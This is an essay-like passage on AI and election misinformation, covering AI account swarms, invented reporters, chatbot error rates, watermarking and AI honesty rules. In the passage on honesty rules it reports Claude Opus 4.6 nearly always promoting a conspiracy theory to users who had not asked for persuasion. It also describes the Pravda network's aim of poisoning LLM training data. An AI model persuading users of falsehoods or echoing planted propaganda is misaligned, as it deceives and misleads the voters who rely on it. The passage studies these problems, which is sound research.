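Several people who agree are better evidence than one if they did not copy each other. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a rumour is true and thinks any one stranger is right two times in three. If five strangers independently post that it is true, she should be 97 per cent sure. But if one operator runs all five accounts and is no more reliable than any other stranger, the reader should be only 67 per cent sure.

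Fake accounts can also make honest agreement less convincing. If the reader thinks there is an even chance that one operator runs all five accounts, she should be about 70 per cent sure that their claim is true. Even if the accounts belong to five honest strangers, they would then persuade her hardly more than one stranger would.

Fake accounts run by the same operator used to be detectable because they posted the same text at the same times. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that LLMs could remove this clue. It describes a "swarm" of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, vary what they write, respond to other users and pursue a shared aim with little human help. One person could run thousands of them. The researchers present the harms as conditional, and note that the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016,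 where 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

The campaigns that investigators have found are cruder. CNA reports that in early October 2026 a Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger used more than 50 fake accounts to publish over 150,000 posts on X, and over 1,000 automated accounts boosted them. Three China-linked groups of accounts got most of their attention from within their own circles. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) reports that some American campaign ads also used AI to generate crowds or constituents, a simpler way to fake public support.

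In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. They expect people to use AI to run such campaigns before AI runs them alone. But a swarm that worked as the theory predicts would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for accounts that all post the same text.

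### Invented reporters

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. The stories appeared under the names of seven reporters who did not exist. The operatives used ChatGPT to invent the reporters and write the stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

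This is a clear case of what Levy called epistemic pollution. Readers who trusted a local newspaper were relying on its editor to know who wrote for it. Competent prose used to be some evidence that a freelance journalist had done the work. It is now almost no evidence of that, so editors need to check the person as well as the article. Small outlets probably have the least time to do this.

The operation had run since July 2025, and most of its articles were about relations between the United States and Iran, not the midterms. Nobody has published evidence of what readers thought of them. We also can't judge how easy the deception was from the number of stories, because that count leaves out the editors who turned the invented reporters down.

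Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues mention another state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, readers did not find its articles less credible than before. AI may therefore let propagandists publish more without losing credibility.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

A forger has to find an audience, but a chatbot already has one because people come to it with questions. About half of American adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Far fewer use them for politics. In another Pew survey, cited in Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), 8 per cent said they had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election.

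Audits of the answers seem to conflict. Bode and Groome describe an audit by the Princeton researcher Kevin Greene in which most answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though less often in Spanish. But Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four leading chatbots, and nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

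Both could be right, because a chatbot has more chances to make an error in a long answer. If an answer makes ten claims, and each has a 95.6 per cent chance of being accurate, about 36 per cent of such answers will contain at least one error. A voter who asks for a briefing on the candidates therefore has a fair chance of being told something false, even if chatbots usually get the date of the election right.

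An answer can also mislead by leaving things out. In an audit reported by CyberScoop, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in primaries for governor 88.9 per cent of the time. A voter who sees two real names may conclude that only two people are running.

Results on whether chatbots repeat other people's falsehoods are also mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots gave false claims in reply to 35 per cent of its news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year before, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). A year later, the think tank ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 per cent of the time, although two hedged in about a fifth of their answers. Newer models may be better, but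 the tests used different questions, and election myths are well known and easy to look up.

Some propagandists seem to be writing for chatbots. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues infer that the articles are meant to be collected by software that gathers text for training LLMs. They fear that models will absorb the network's stories each time developers retrain them.

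A small test gives some reason for optimism. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them said the question had a false premise. But the story was prominent, and fact-checkers had already examined it. A harder test would be propaganda about an obscure subject, where the network's articles might be most of what a chatbot can find.

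### Whether limited attention protects people

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people could already find more falsehoods than they wanted, so most additional ones would go unread. They also expected better fakes to add little, because crude ones already satisfied people who wanted to believe them. Others were much more alarmed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* quotes an early warning of a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

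The UK study mostly fits the sceptics' view. Apart from some conspiracy theories, the fakes closely followed what was already in the news, so their makers seem to have been supplying an existing audience. People saw the 112 fakes tens of millions of times over 15 months. Even 60 million views would be less than one per person in Britain, though the 112 are only a sample of what was circulating.

The midterms passed without the disruption that many people had feared, but the results are a poor test of AI ads because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them. More than 90 per cent of the spending on these ads supported Republicans, KPBS reports, and many of them lost. El-Sayed won his race. A losing candidate may still have gained votes from an ad. If it persuaded one voter in every hundred to switch from the Democrat to the Republican, a Republican who would have lost by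 eight points would lose by six, and commentators would say that the ad had failed.

The spending is better evidence for the sceptics than the results are. CNA describes the $187 million spent on about 300 ads, roughly $620,000 each, as the cost of promoting them. AI had made the scenes much cheaper to produce, but campaigns still had to pay to show them to voters.

Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, gives a gloomier explanation for why deepfakes have not swung elections. Fakes have been good enough to do harm since at least 2019, when fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone and persuaded an employee to send them $243,000. Cavedon-Taylor suggests that politics is already so full of spin and lies that a few fakes make little difference, and that deepfakes could do more damage in a country whose voters had learned to expect the truth. If so, deepfakes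 would be a reason against making politics more truthful, though not necessarily a decisive one. Cavedon-Taylor offers this as a possibility, not a finding. Researchers could test it by comparing how voters react to fakes in countries with more and less honest politics.

The sceptics' argument is strongest for posts that compete for a crowd's attention. A fraudster needs only one person to answer the phone. The Iranian operatives relied on the readers of existing newspapers, and people who question a chatbot are already paying attention. In these cases, making falsehoods easier to produce can increase the harm they do even if public demand for them stays the same.

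Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the bigger danger was a slow loss of trust in institutions, which election results cannot show. In the experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, trust did fall, but only slightly, and the readers went on to use the newspaper more.

### How checkers recognise AI fakes

Full Fact's articles show which methods of checking still work. The table gives the number of cases, out of 112, in which checkers used each kind of evidence. Many cases involved several kinds.

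| Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| Glitches in the picture or sound | 68 |
| Details that conflict with verified facts | 63 |
| No credible report of the supposed event | 60 |
| Resemblance to earlier fakes | 47 |
| Watermarks or written disclaimers | 36 |
| A statement from the person or company concerned | 32 |
| Expert analysis | 19 |

Glitches are the most common evidence that content is AI-generated, but they are also the least likely to remain useful. One picture of Iranian soldiers with captured Americans included a soldier with three hands. Fact-checkers already see fewer such mistakes than they did three years ago.

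Other methods work even when the forger makes no mistakes. When a picture seemed to show a satellite brought down by an Iranian missile, Full Fact pointed out that companies and governments would probably have detected the debris. Better software can't defeat this kind of check, because the forger would have to fake everyone else's records too. But the check works only for events that other people would have noticed. If a recording seems to catch a politician insulting voters in a private room, there may be nothing to compare it with. Full Fact has also found sound recordings especially hard to verify, partly because a human impressionist could have made them.

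Fact-checkers also need time, access and an audience. Meta and X have replaced professional fact-checking with notes written by users, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that political pressure and a lack of reliable sources can steer fact-checkers in Ethiopia and Mali away from sensitive claims. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so someone who hears a rumour on the radio or from a neighbour may never see the correction online.

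### Labels and records of origin

Developers can make fakes easier to recognise by marking whatever their systems produce. Google's SynthID hides an invisible signal in a picture's pixels, which Google's software can detect. Full Fact found Google's marks in 18 of the 112 cases, and 13 of those were detectable only with SynthID. OpenAI began a similar programme in 2026.

Another method attaches a signed record to a file, showing where it came from and how it was edited. C2PA is an industry standard for doing this. The record could help an honest photographer more than a watermark on fakes could, because she could produce it if a politician dismissed her picture as AI-generated. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues warn that few members of the public understand or use these tools.

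Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, are doubtful about watermarks. Attackers can remove up to 99 per cent of the signal, for example by having another model regenerate the picture, and can forge a mark to make real work look synthetic. Companies use incompatible systems, and some downloadable models add no mark. The absence of a watermark therefore means little, although finding one is good evidence that a work is synthetic.

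Labels that the public can see have the same weakness. International Business Times UK reports that only 27 per cent of the AI ads in the midterms carried a disclaimer. Suppose 20 of every 100 ads a voter sees use AI. At that rate, about five of them would carry a label, and about 15 of the 95 unlabelled ads would also use AI. A missing label would lower the chance that an ad uses AI only from 20 to about 15 per cent, so a voter who took it as a sign that the ad was real would often be wrong.

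Germani and Spitale also object that labels encourage people to confuse "synthetic" with "false". The ad against James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, shows how hard the two are to separate. In it, a computer-generated Talarico read out social media posts that he had written years before, then added "So true", which he had not said. The "AI generated" label, in small type, was accurate but didn't help viewers tell his real words from the invented ones.

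In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half of them saw it labeled as written by ChatGPT. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in the policy. It did not change their support for the policy or make them more worried about misinformation in general.

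It is reassuring that doubt about one article did not spread to the rest of the news. But people rated the article lower because it was labeled as AI-written, without having found a mistake in it. Such a label can help people tell true from false only if AI-written articles are false more often than others. When an AI-written article is accurate, the label makes people doubt something true.

### Suspicion of human authors

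People also suspect that AI wrote a text when it carries no label. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical reviews of bestselling books on Amazon. In 4.4 per cent of them, the reviewer suspected that AI had written the book. For books about generative AI the figure was 35.1 per cent, but suspicion appeared in every category, including gardening.

Some of these reviewers had good evidence, such as passages that were obviously ChatGPT replies or an author who did not seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Dibia could not determine who wrote the books, so we can't tell from the study how many honest authors came under suspicion. If readers had to judge by style alone, they would probably suspect many honest authors, because in earlier experiments most people could hardly tell AI writing from human writing.

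An accused author is in much the same position as an honest seller in Akerlof's market, because readers cannot see the real work behind the book. Some people have started to advertise that their work is human-made. Talarico's own ads ended with the line "Made by humans, not A.I.", which a dishonest campaign could copy effortlessly.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

AI could make falsehoods easier to check as well as easier to produce. LLMs can already talk people out of conspiracy theories. But *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) found that people who relied on such help may have become worse at telling true from false on their own.

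Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake, and discussed them with GPT-4o. Their accuracy improved by 21 per cent on average when they had its help. When they judged new items without it, they did 15.3 per cent worse by the fourth week than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

If these figures are accurate, a reader would gain overall only if she asked the chatbot about more than roughly 42 per cent of what she read. But the study was small, and each person judged only a few new items at a time, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

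The chatbot also had an advantage in the study, because Rani and colleagues had removed the six of their original 55 items that it misjudged. In ordinary use, people would sometimes rely on a chatbot that was wrong, as many of the students who argued with GPT-4.5 did.

Chatbots are also much better at checking some things than others. When the Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections. But Ahmed reports that most of them could not recognise AI-generated pictures, sound or video, even when they had made the material themselves. A chatbot can therefore help a voter check a familiar rumour, but is much less useful for checking a new video.

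### Rules against lying for AI systems

Developers could also train their systems not to say false things. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed that developers should prevent "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as likely to be false. It is hard to establish whether an AI system is lying, because that depends on what it believes, but outsiders can test for negligent falsehoods without knowing its beliefs. Evans and his colleagues also warned that whoever decides what counts as true could abuse that power.

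Some developers have since published honesty rules. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out even white lies, which makes it stricter than Bok. It does not treat a user-requested persuasive essay or role-play as lying, because neither is a sincere assertion. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models not to mislead users.

Models with similar rules have behaved differently. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it had been told to promote, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always tried to promote it. The exception for persuasive writing does not clearly cover what Claude did, because the people it was talking to had not asked for such writing.

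A model that never lied to its users could still help them lie to other people. The Iranian operatives presumably knew that their reporters were imaginary, so ChatGPT could write the copy without deceiving them. The Brennan Center likewise found that chatbots that rejected false claims about elections would still make fake election pictures on request. Preventing this requires a rule about what a model will help with, which is harder to write than a rule against lying to users because some people may have honest uses for the same material, such as a novelist who needs an imaginary reporter.

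A company can enforce its rules on its own service, as OpenAI did when it stopped the Iranian operation, but not on models that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small downloadable models, running on ordinary hardware, cut the time and cost of writing short political posts in the voices of invented people. Nobody has yet tested how well these models work in a real campaign.
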